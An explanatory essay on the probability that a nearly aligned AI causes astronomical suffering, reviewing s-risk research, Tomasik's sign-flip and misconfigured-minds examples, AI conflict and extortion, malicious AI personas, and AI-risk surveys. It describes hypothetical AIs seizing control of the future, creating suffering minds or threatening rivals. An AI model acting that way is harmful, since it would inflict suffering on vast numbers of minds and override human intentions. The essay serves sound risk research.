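# How likely is it that nearly aligned AI would cause astronomical suffering?

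## What is a near miss in AI alignment, and how could it cause astronomical suffering?

AI alignment is the problem of getting a powerful AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Writers often illustrate failure with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which uses up the Earth, people included, as raw material. Such an AI has *unrelated values*, meaning goals with no connection to human ones. Researchers who put the prevention of suffering first have worried about a *near miss*, in which developers almost succeed. The AI would care about minds, happiness and much else that people care about, but with an important error. They fear that such an AI could produce far more suffering than the paperclip maximiser would.

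### Extinction and astronomical suffering

Human extinction differs from astronomical suffering, which requires vast numbers of minds to exist and have bad lives. An engineered plague that killed everyone would close off most routes to suffering on a cosmic scale, because nobody would be left to settle space. A humanity that survived could spread across galaxies and take something like factory farming along. Extinction caused by AI could still be followed by astronomical suffering, because the AI would go on existing and may build minds of its own. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing suffering on this scale, Lukas Gloor pointed out that outcomes in which AI destroys humanity might still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

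In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put both events under one heading, existential risk, which he defined as a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. David Althaus and Gloor objected to this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They wanted a separate term, *suffering risk* or *s-risk*, which they say the essayist Brian Tomasik coined. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to all the suffering expected in the future. If an event created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, there would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Althaus and Gloor still count such an event as an s-risk, because they compare the suffering it causes with other suffering, not with happiness.

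Many people would gladly take that future over extinction, so an s-risk is not the same as a *worse-than-extinction outcome*. Whether a future is worse than extinction depends on one's *exchange rate*, the number of units of happiness it takes to outweigh one comparable unit of suffering. Under *suffering-focused ethics*, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness, the rate is high or no amount of happiness is enough. Gloor also calls moral views *downside-focused* if in practice they favour preventing bad futures, and *upside-focused* if they favour securing very good ones. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a *hyperexistential* risk as the risk of an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

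*Astronomical suffering* is suffering far beyond anything in Earth's history. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines s-risks by this absolute standard. It cites estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. With that many minds, even if only a tiny fraction were miserable, their suffering would exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. A relative standard instead compares an event's suffering with the amount already expected in the future. The two standards usually cover the same futures, but they can differ for someone who already expects enormous suffering, since only a still larger event would meet the relative standard.

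### Why a small error could be worse than a large one

Tomasik discusses the idea at length in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He uses "near miss" in a dictionary sense, to mean something that falls just short of success. In alignment, a near miss causes harm because the AI's goals are slightly wrong. Safety engineers, by contrast, use the phrase for an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have, as when two aircraft pass too close and land safely.

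An AI with almost human values may well have a reason to create minds for their own sake, which an AI with unrelated values would lack. Tomasik expects some AIs with almost human values to create many creatures that people would sympathise with. Any flaw in the AI's values may then harm all of those creatures. Tomasik also gives a general test for a near miss, which applies outside AI too. Someone tries to convey a goal to someone else, the goal changes slightly on the way, and the result is worse than if the first person had said nothing. Mercy releases are an example among humans. Some Buddhist organisations order birds in bulk to set them free, and hunters wait nearby to trap them again, a trade that would not exist if nobody cared about the birds.

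In SignFlip, the first of Tomasik's two AI examples, an AI holds a perfect copy of humanity's *utility function*, V. A utility function is a formula that gives every possible outcome a score, with higher scores for better outcomes, and Tomasik assumes humanity has one only for the sake of the example. The AI's makers tell it to maximise V, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory and it maximises −V instead, which is the same as minimising V. It now has a *reversed goal*, one that ranks outcomes in the opposite order to the one its makers intended. The AI would spread through every galaxy within its reach and fill them with torment, death and whatever else people regard as evil.

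Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against errors caused by cosmic rays. Tomasik is slightly more worried about human sign errors, though independent teams could each write the utility function and compare results. Reversals also occur in ordinary life. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a warning about Podesta's email account was genuine. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which let the hackers in. A correct answer or gibberish would have done no harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites a small-scale precedent in machine learning, a bug at OpenAI that made a language model maximise the outputs people rated poorly.

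In SignFlip, specifying human values more accurately makes the outcome worse, because the AI can aim more precisely at their opposite. If campaigners persuade humanity to care about insects and the sign then flips, the future contains tormented insects that would not otherwise have existed.

In the other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask their AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The goal isn't reversed, and the AI tries to achieve it, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it builds are a little abnormal and might have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks this example is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, though still too simple.

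Both futures would be terrible, but Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower in MisconfiguredMinds. After a sign flip, suffering is part of what the AI optimises for, so the AI has an incentive to search for arrangements of matter that produce more of it. In MisconfiguredMinds it is *incidental suffering*, a by-product of the AI's aims. How bad the minds' lives are depends on how far the AI's notion of happiness has drifted from the human one, and nothing pushes them towards the worst possible state. Such an AI might even have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating the most extreme agony, such as that of being eaten alive.

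Tomasik illustrates the gap with an invented number, supposing that the future can be expected to contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If SignFlip produced the maximum, a one-in-a-million chance of it would then add as much expected suffering as the rest of the future combined. The calculation is simplistic, as Tomasik says. It also assumes that SignFlip would produce the maximum, although an AI that minimised everything people value would spend some of its resources on evils other than suffering. Still, the point about optimisation does not depend on the exact figure. A very rare kind of near miss could account for most of the expected suffering from near misses, so a low probability is not enough to show that the risk is unimportant.

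### Less exotic cases

Gloor's 2016 report describes two kinds of near miss that don't require cosmic rays. In the first, which anticipates MisconfiguredMinds, the AI's goal includes conditions that are supposed to be good for sentient beings but are bad for them because of a programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole. The AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with these "miserable creatures". In the second, the AI cares about minds in the proper way but reasons badly. It may have faulty prior beliefs, a wrong picture of what exists, or a flawed decision theory (the rules by which it chooses between actions), and so it acts in harmful ways that nobody predicted.

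The same report has a separate category for an AI that does exactly what its makers wanted, when what they wanted was bad. For example, religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. Or the makers might give every living person a planet or a galaxy to rule without restriction, and some of those people would be sadists. By 2018 Gloor was willing to loosely call these cases near misses too, because progress in alignment makes it more likely that an AI will share whatever values its creators choose, and the creators may be cruel or careless.

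Careless developers could cause harm through *lock-in*, a state in which the values that govern the future can no longer be changed. Suppose they write a definition of suffering into an AI's goals too early, and the definition leaves out insect-like digital minds. An AI with unrelated values would be just as indifferent to those minds, but an AI that serves people would probably create more of them, because people like having living things around. For instance, it might simulate wild nature for its beauty or fill virtual-reality games with sophisticated characters. Some of these simulated creatures might suffer without anyone counting it.

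In Gloor's last case, an AI has human values without any error. Rival AIs could extort resources from it by threatening to bring about the things it most wants to avoid. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI that fully represents human values also identifies the worst outcome by those values, which is the most effective threat against it.

Any estimate depends on which of these scenarios count as near misses. In the strict sense, a near miss is an alignment attempt that gets an AI's values mostly right but wrong in some respect that matters. The fundamentalists' AI hardly qualifies, since its makers got what they asked for. The locked-in definition fits much better. A researcher who counts cruel creators and extortion will arrive at a higher probability than one who counts only technical errors, even if they agree on how likely each scenario is. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide divides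 s-risks into incidental, agential (intentional harm) and natural ones. It classifies both the reversed goal and an AI with a flawed conception of happiness as agential, whereas Tomasik treats the latter as a source of incidental suffering.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than the usual references to it. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, which was on the discussion forum LessWrong by May 2012, argued that a nearly friendly AI can be more dangerous than one whose makers never tried to make it friendly. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI.) Its examples are gruesome, but most are not about suffering. In one, an AI that loves humankind decides to put it down like a sick dog, and releases a virus that makes everyone blissfully happy until they die. Open Philanthropy (2013) hosts notes from an October 2013 conversation about the Machine Intelligence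 Research Institute's strategy. One participant wondered how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones in the space of possible minds, and expected to learn the answer only by trying to build such systems.

Tomasik cites Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses. By June 2016 the term was a heading in Gloor's report. Sotala and Gloor's paper came out in December 2017. Yudkowsky's page, last revised on 5 December 2017, proposes a design rule that any AI should be far, in the space of possible designs, from one that would be worse than death. An AI that maximises V breaks this rule because its design is too close to that of an AI that maximises −V. Gloor's broader list followed in 2018. Tomasik's essay is undated, but it draws on Yudkowsky's page and refers to 2017 and 2018 in the past tense, so it is probably the latest of these texts. It adds a curve on which near-miss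 risk rises and then falls as alignment research progresses.

### Three probabilities

None of this yet gives a likelihood, and people who state one may have any of three quantities in mind:

- the probability of any s-risk, that is, of suffering on that scale from whatever cause;
- the probability of an s-risk caused by a near miss;
- the probability of astronomical suffering given a near miss, that is, on the supposition that a near miss has already occurred.

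The last of these is one factor in the probability of an s-risk caused by a near miss. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI comes to control the long-term future, a 10% chance that its values are then a near miss, and a 2% chance that a near miss leads to astronomical suffering. The product is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. The 2% can be broken down further. It might consist of a 20% chance that the error is of a kind that makes minds suffer, a 50% chance that nobody corrects it before lock-in, and a 20% chance that the AI then creates such minds in astronomical numbers (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02). Two people who hold exactly these beliefs could report "2%" and "0.1%" and seem to disagree by a factor of twenty.

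The probability of any s-risk is larger still, because it also includes conflict between AIs, sadistic dictators, suffering that an AI with unrelated values causes as a side effect, and the suffering of wild animals that settlers spread to other planets. Althaus and Gloor stress that such routes add up, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.6%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and even if the total were high, we wouldn't know how much of the risk came from near misses.

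The conditional figure of 2% has to cover only suffering caused by the error in the AI's values. A nearly aligned AI might also run simulations that contain suffering minds for the same practical reasons as a paperclip maximiser would. If the 2% included that suffering, the multiplication above would wrongly attribute it to the error.

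## What do suffering-risk researchers say about the probability?

Researchers who work on s-risks seldom give numerical probabilities for them. They mostly make comparisons, such as "less likely than extinction", or argue that the probability is too high to ignore. They have written less about how likely near misses are, and much of the evidence on that point comes indirectly from what they have chosen to study.

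### The probability of any s-risk

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 beginner's guide, thinks the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. In a footnote, DiGiovanni concedes that "a case has not been presented for s-risks being highly probable". Some decision theorists think it is irrational to prefer reducing a tiny probability of a terrible outcome over reducing a much more likely but milder harm. DiGiovanni argues only that s-risks might not be improbable enough for this objection to apply.

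The guide gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to steer the future towards goals other than more suffering. But technological progress could make space settlement possible and give powerful agents the means to cause far more suffering than anyone can today. Such agents might use those means if it served their goals, even if they didn't want anyone to suffer. DiGiovanni's main precedent is factory farming. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. This is decent evidence that indifference and cheap technology can greatly increase suffering. It is weaker evidence about near misses, because in a near miss the AI's makers have tried to make it care about the minds it affects.

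Althaus and Gloor sounded more alarmed in their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They called astronomical suffering "a likely outcome" in a heading, but concluded only that its probability is hard to assess and "significant". They still expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, but they disagreed with prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) who had privately estimated that happiness would outweigh suffering by a million to one. Althaus and Gloor replied that such an extreme ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence, and that allowing for unknown causes of suffering should bring the ratio closer to one to one.

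A ratio of happiness to suffering is different from the probability of an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk had ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so someone who accepts the million-to-one ratio could consistently think s-risks are likely.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala said it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates", though an s-risk did seem plausible "with a reasonable probability". He was then an associate researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, as the Center was called at the time. He reported that some people there felt extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, but that this depended on many assumptions. Max Daniel had made a slightly weaker claim in a 2017 talk, that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused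 by AI.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether anyone had formally compared the two kinds of risk, and Sotala knew of no such analysis. The closest was risk researcher Seth Baum's work on fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of failures could produce a disaster. Baum had applied them to nuclear war and to catastrophes from unaligned AI. Near the end, Perry called s-risks comparable in probability to existential risks as part of a longer closing remark, and Sotala answered "Yeah, exactly", but the exchange was too casual to count as an estimate.

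It may look as if the Center's researchers became more optimistic between 2018 and 2023. They may also have been talking about different events. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper separates three outcomes:

- an *astronomical suffering outcome*, in which some part of the population suffers terribly and the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history;
- a *net suffering outcome*, in which, at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones;
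- a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history.

Sotala's example of an astronomical suffering outcome is a future with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. Such a future is much easier to arrive at than a pan-generational outcome, in which most of the people who ever live are miserable. Someone could therefore believe that an astronomical suffering outcome is more likely than extinction and that a pan-generational one is much less likely. DiGiovanni's comparison covers only "the worst s-risks", whereas Sotala's colleagues were speaking of extreme suffering more broadly.

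Tobias Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate research organisation. His *S-risk FAQ* (2017) adopted Althaus and Gloor's definition of s-risks. According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) treats s-risks as "not negligible". Baumann adds that present actions can make them more or less likely, and concludes that preventing them is a sound priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, subtitled "We Should Not Ignore S-risks", uses the same threshold in its title.

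Whether a probability counts as non-negligible depends on the stakes. People routinely ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of rain, but no airline would ignore the same chance of a crash. So two people could both call s-risks non-negligible when one means 20% and the other means 0.1%.

### Gloor's 40-to-1 estimate

Gloor did offer a number in 2018, for a different quantity. It concerns a near-ideal future, in which civilisation spreads across many galaxies and contains almost as much happiness, or whatever else is worth having, as is physically possible. Such a future may still contain some suffering. Gloor estimated that it is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space settlement leads to much less happiness. If every future with space settlement fell into one of these two groups, the near-ideal future would have a probability of

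1 / (1 + 40) ≈ 2.4%,

given that space settlement happens at all.

Before adjusting for other people's opinions, Gloor was more pessimistic and thought the near-ideal future about 100 times less likely, which gives roughly 1% on the same assumption. The published ratio is a compromise with more optimistic people. Both figures are personal judgements rather than results from a model. Gloor reasoned that a future can fall short of the ideal in far more ways than it can reach it, that competition is hard to control, and that humans have a poor record of planning ahead.

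Gloor also listed developments that might raise the probability of some kind of utopia, given space settlement, to about 10%. His examples included a country eliminating poverty through redistribution without serious side effects, many countries banning factory farming within a couple of decades, a far-reaching agreement between leading countries on AI or the climate, and alignment breakthroughs that persuaded the field's pessimists.

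The larger group in the 40-to-1 ratio includes futures in which most people are happy but civilisation achieves only a fraction of what it could, so the ratio does not mean 40 dystopias for every utopia. Gloor separately described a dystopia in which astronomical numbers of minds exist, 90% of them suffer at medium intensity, 10% suffer strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness. Gloor thought that futures this bad are very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain at least some happiness, or even a great deal of it. The 40-to-1 ratio is compatible with very different probabilities of such a dystopia, such as one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

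The same essay assumes a 10% probability of the dystopia at one point, but only to show why someone who wants to reduce suffering should work on preventing the worst futures. When a reader later asked whether anyone had assigned even ballpark probabilities to the essay's s-risk scenarios, Gloor answered that nobody had done so "in any principled way". Gloor also doubted that people's priorities often depend on such probabilities, because their moral views lead them to demand very different levels of risk before they act.

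### How likely are near misses?

DiGiovanni's guide describes three ways in which an AI might come to create suffering on purpose:

1. Training could favour a preference for harming others, perhaps for the same reasons that evolution favoured spite and vengefulness in some humans, or the AI could pick up vengefulness by imitating human text.
2. The AI's makers could narrowly miss when trying to give it a concern for suffering.
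3. AIs with different goals could come into conflict and use suffering as a weapon or a threat.

The order isn't a ranking, and the guide gives no probability for any of them. DiGiovanni's argument about near misses gives a reason to think that a nearly aligned AI is more likely to want suffering than an AI with a random goal. Most of the goals an AI could have have nothing to do with suffering, so most failures of alignment would not produce an AI that wants more of it. But a training process that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions, and it "might be relatively easy" for an error to reverse that concern, so that the AI seeks suffering. The argument doesn't establish whether the chance rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion or from 1% to 10%. DiGiovanni also thinks that creating suffering is an unlikely goal for any given agent to have.

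Gloor wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of near misses, futures in which an AI realises human values imperfectly, would probably contain no more suffering than a typical future with an unaligned AI. The worst of them, though, might contain more suffering than an average s-risk. On this view, almost all the danger of near misses comes from a small share of them, but Gloor didn't estimate how small.

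Gloor used these judgements to assess alignment research from the standpoint of someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering. An AI that cares about suffering would avoid much of the suffering an indifferent one might cause, for instance by running fewer or less detailed simulations of minds, or by designing its worker programs to be happy most of the time. Gloor weighed this benefit against the chance that research would turn an otherwise indifferent AI into a terrible near miss, and concluded that alignment work is "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. Even "neutral" would be hard to defend if near misses were both common and usually catastrophic.

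DiGiovanni is somewhat more cautious than Gloor and doubts that alignment work is "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. DiGiovanni writes in the guide that alignment work reduces some s-risks, since an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of suffering computations or start destructive conflicts. But DiGiovanni also warns that better alignment could help a cruel ruler control a powerful AI, that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering, and that near misses could become more likely. These doubts are compatible with Gloor's view that alignment work is slightly positive on average.

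Tomasik, who has thought about near misses in more detail than most, gives no firm opinion. In the essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik finds it unclear whether nearly aligned AIs pose a greater total risk of suffering than paperclip maximisers or fully aligned AIs do. The small chance of a reversed goal might make their risk greater, but Tomasik claims not to know enough to say. Tomasik's curve shows near-miss risk rising and then falling as alignment research progresses. It leaves out every other source of suffering, so total s-risk could fall even while near-miss risk rises. Tomasik doesn't estimate how high the peak is or which side of it we are on.

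### How the Center ranks near misses against other causes

In the 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala listed ways in which AI could cause astronomical suffering, including the flawed realisation of human values. One example was an AI that learns values from history and gives too much weight to periods that celebrated cruelty. Sotala didn't rank the items. Perry suggested that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause astronomical suffering out of malevolence. Sotala agreed, but saw a major risk in processes that aren't malevolent and still have incentives to produce suffering.

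The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its emphasis towards deliberate harm. In a post introducing its work on systems of several AIs, it ranked several agential s-risks "among the largest s-risks in expectation". Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) described the Center's primary concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AIs.

By the end of 2025, malicious character traits in AI had joined conflict as a top concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. The Center regards malicious personas as an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks. It has also tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in general. The review doesn't name near misses as a priority for 2026.

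In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* extended the concern to AIs that might want to cause suffering outside any conflict, and put more weight on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center's other current agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), deals with conflict. It proposes changes to how AIs bargain that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they began with. For example, two AIs might agree in advance to settle a dispute less destructively if negotiations failed. According to the Center's *Research* page, these two agendas cover most of its present work, and its 2020 list of priorities is out of date. None of the 2026 titles on that page is about near misses.

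Malevolent people also receive less attention than AI conflict and malicious AI motives. The persona agenda mentions cruel rulers mainly as a warning of what an AI with similar traits might do. The best-known work on the subject is an essay that Althaus, then at the Center, wrote with Baumann in 2020. Baumann described the essay as his most upvoted post on the Effective Altruism Forum when he introduced the Center for Reducing Suffering there. In the guide, DiGiovanni suggests that cruel people may be easier to stop than harmful AIs, because AIs' behavior could be much harder to predict.

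The Center therefore mainly researches AI conflict and malicious AI motives. It does less work on malevolent people and has no separate programme on near misses. In 2023 the guide still listed near misses among the problems that targeted research should address, along with conflict between AIs, some questions in decision theory, coordination and security at AI companies, and the study of future civilisations. But DiGiovanni described several lines of research in the guide on preventing conflict and none specifically on preventing near misses.

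This is only weak evidence that the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks near misses are improbable. A ranking "in expectation" multiplies probability by severity, so a less likely cause can come first if it would be much worse. Research priorities also depend on where progress is possible. In early 2025, the Center's *2025 Plans* set the goal of becoming a recognised leader in one area likely to matter for s-risks, partly to build relationships with AI companies and government institutes. Work on malicious personas suits that goal because, according to the Center's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, preventing them would probably reduce extinction risk as well. The Center also writes in its persona agenda that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", which is why it prefers research that would be useful in many scenarios.

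The categories also overlap. Suppose a company trains a model to be kind, but a subtle fault in the training makes it sadistic. The Center could study this as a malicious persona, and under DiGiovanni's guide it could count as a near miss. Either way, it would be an agential s-risk. If many near misses would take this form, the Center's current work covers more of the problem than the titles suggest.

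### Do many unlikely paths add up to a considerable risk?

Nobody can confidently estimate the probability of any single scenario, so s-risk researchers often argue from the number of scenarios. Althaus and Gloor warn that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many scenarios will happen, and cite psychological research on the *disjunction fallacy*. People sometimes even judge that at least one of several events is less likely to happen than a particular one of them. One explanation is that they start from the small probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough upwards. An essay by the Center for Reducing Suffering makes the same case by saying there are "many ways to lose", because humanity would have to avoid every one of them to avoid an s-risk.

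The earlier figure of 9.6% for ten paths at 1% each (1 − 0.99¹⁰) assumes that the paths are independent, meaning that one path occurring doesn't change the probability of the others. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1%, if the paths always occurred together, to 10%, if no two could occur together.

The possible paths to astronomical suffering share some of the same conditions. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a proof that digital minds are impossible would not remove the risks from industrial animal farming or authoritarian rule. But both would probably have to spread beyond Earth to cause astronomical suffering, so neither is likely to if nobody ever settles space.

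The table uses invented numbers to show how such a shared condition affects the total. In every row, each of the ten paths has an overall probability of 1%. The paths are independent if the condition holds and impossible if it doesn't.

| Probability of the shared condition | Probability of each path if the condition holds | Probability of at least one path |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 8.0% |
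| 5% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |

If the paths all depend on a shared condition with a probability of 20%, the total falls only from 9.6% to 8.0%. It falls steeply when the shared condition is improbable and the paths become likely once it is met. For example, someone who thinks space settlement is almost impossible has little reason to raise their estimate because of a long list of things that could go wrong afterwards.

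A related but more serious mistake is to treat a conditional probability as an unconditional one. People often imagine a future full of spaceships and digital minds and then estimate how likely something in it is to go wrong. If they arrived at 1% for each path this way, the 1% is conditional on that future, which all the paths depend on. With a 20% chance of that future, the true total is 20% of 9.6%, or about 1.9%.

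Inflated estimates weaken the argument further. If each of the ten paths has a probability of 0.1% rather than 1%, the total is about 1% rather than almost 10%. Nobody has records of past s-risks that would help tell a 1% path from a 0.1% one, and it is natural to say "1%" for anything that seems unlikely but possible. If only one path deserves its 1% and the other nine deserve 0.01% each, the total is about 1.1%, barely more than the probability of the first path alone.

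The length of the list is also somewhat arbitrary. An author could split each of the ten paths in two, for instance by separating conflict between AIs on Earth from conflict with AIs elsewhere. Splitting the paths shouldn't change the total, but if each of the twenty still feels like a 1% risk and they are independent, the total rises to 18.2%.

These errors can go in either direction. Althaus and Gloor argue that people avoid thinking about horrible futures and are prone to wishful thinking, which would make their estimates too low. People who spend years describing such futures may overestimate their probability because they have become easy to imagine. In a detailed story, it can also be easy to overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. If a path has four steps and each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the whole path has about a 0.8% chance.

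History gives some support to the individual paths. Gloor's examples include the suffering of wild animals under natural selection, the Holocaust as a product of hatred towards an out-group, factory farming as a product of indifference, and the treatment of civilians in war. Gloor also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a third world war. The severity of wars and other disasters may follow a *power law*, a distribution in which a few enormous events account for most of the harm. If so, we can learn little about the worst cases from a long quiet period. For the same reason, we can't use the historical record to estimate how probable those cases are. The record shows that several of the causes exist and that people have not eliminated them, but not how often they would persist and spread on a cosmic scale.

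Even a sound version of the argument would raise only the overall probability of an s-risk, not the probability of one caused by a near miss. A near miss would also rule out some of the other paths, because an AI in control of the future cannot have both unrelated values and nearly human ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI with unrelated values causes astronomical suffering and a 0.1% chance that a near miss does. Better alignment research might change these to 0.5% and 0.3%. The combined probability would fall from 1.1% to 0.8%, even though the near-miss risk tripled. The expected amount of suffering could still rise if near misses produced more than two and a half times as much suffering as the failures they replaced.

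## What do surveys and other AI researchers say?

AI researchers and forecasters have given many probabilities for catastrophe from AI, but very few for suffering. The worst outcome listed in the largest surveys is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Participants who think something worse could happen can't report how likely they think it is.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Katja Grace, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Participants then divided 100% probability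 among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports answers from 2,704 people. Their median probabilities were 10% for "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, because some participants gave it a high probability.

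A participant who feared the mass torture of digital minds would have had to put it in the same category as extinction. Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the medians were again 5% or 10%. Since these answers were close to those for "extremely bad", Grace and colleagues suggest that participants mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. In an *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts also treats the "extremely bad" question as a check on the extinction questions.

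The inference is reasonable, but the comparison is too coarse to detect a small probability. Suppose a participant gives the worst category 5%, made up of 4.9% for extinction and 0.1% for something worse. This answer would look the same as one that gives extinction the full 5%, but s-risk researchers would care a great deal about the 0.1%. "Disempowerment" also doesn't specify how people would live afterwards, and they might be as comfortable as pets or in constant pain.

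In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor who works on alignment at a major AI lab gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent disempowerment. If disempowerment includes extinction, that leaves 60% for futures in which people survive without power. A question that combined extinction and disempowerment would have produced only the 85% figure, without showing how much of it was extinction.

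The five categories don't match the definition of an s-risk either. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, would belong under "extremely good". Because the question is about the impact on humanity, a participant could also ignore digital minds and animals.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022, when 738 people took part, to 9% in 2023. A separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, used the same category and found a median of 2%. A newer group of forecasters, whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes as junior AI professionals, was more pessimistic, with three-quarters giving "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction a probability above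 10%. These figures don't show whether researchers have become more or less worried about suffering.

Critics also doubt that the participants represent the field. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported that Dietterich declined after reading the questions because many came from an "existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' worries, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

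### Questions that came closer

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers questions about AI risk. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews. An early version of the questions asked for the probability that a badly built AI would have "negative" consequences, meaning human extinction, and the probability that it would have "extremely negative" consequences, meaning that humans suffer.

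In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". Legg reasoned that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently, and that people would not deliberately design one to maximise human suffering. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces part of Legg's reply.

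Legg's first reason applies to an AI that has no use for people, such as a paperclip maximiser. The second rules out only deliberate cruelty by the AI's makers. Neither covers an AI that wants minds to exist but has a mistaken idea of what is good for them. Kruel later dropped the question about suffering and asked only about extinction within 100 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run smaller but more intensive studies. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median among 88 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 follow-up with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and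 arguing with each other.

By the end of the study, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. These estimates therefore don't cover a huge civilisation full of miserable people.

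They also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. They defined the outcomes to be mutually exclusive, with low well-being listed separately. The groups almost agreed, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants. Both figures cover all the outcomes together, so low well-being could account for most of the total or very little.

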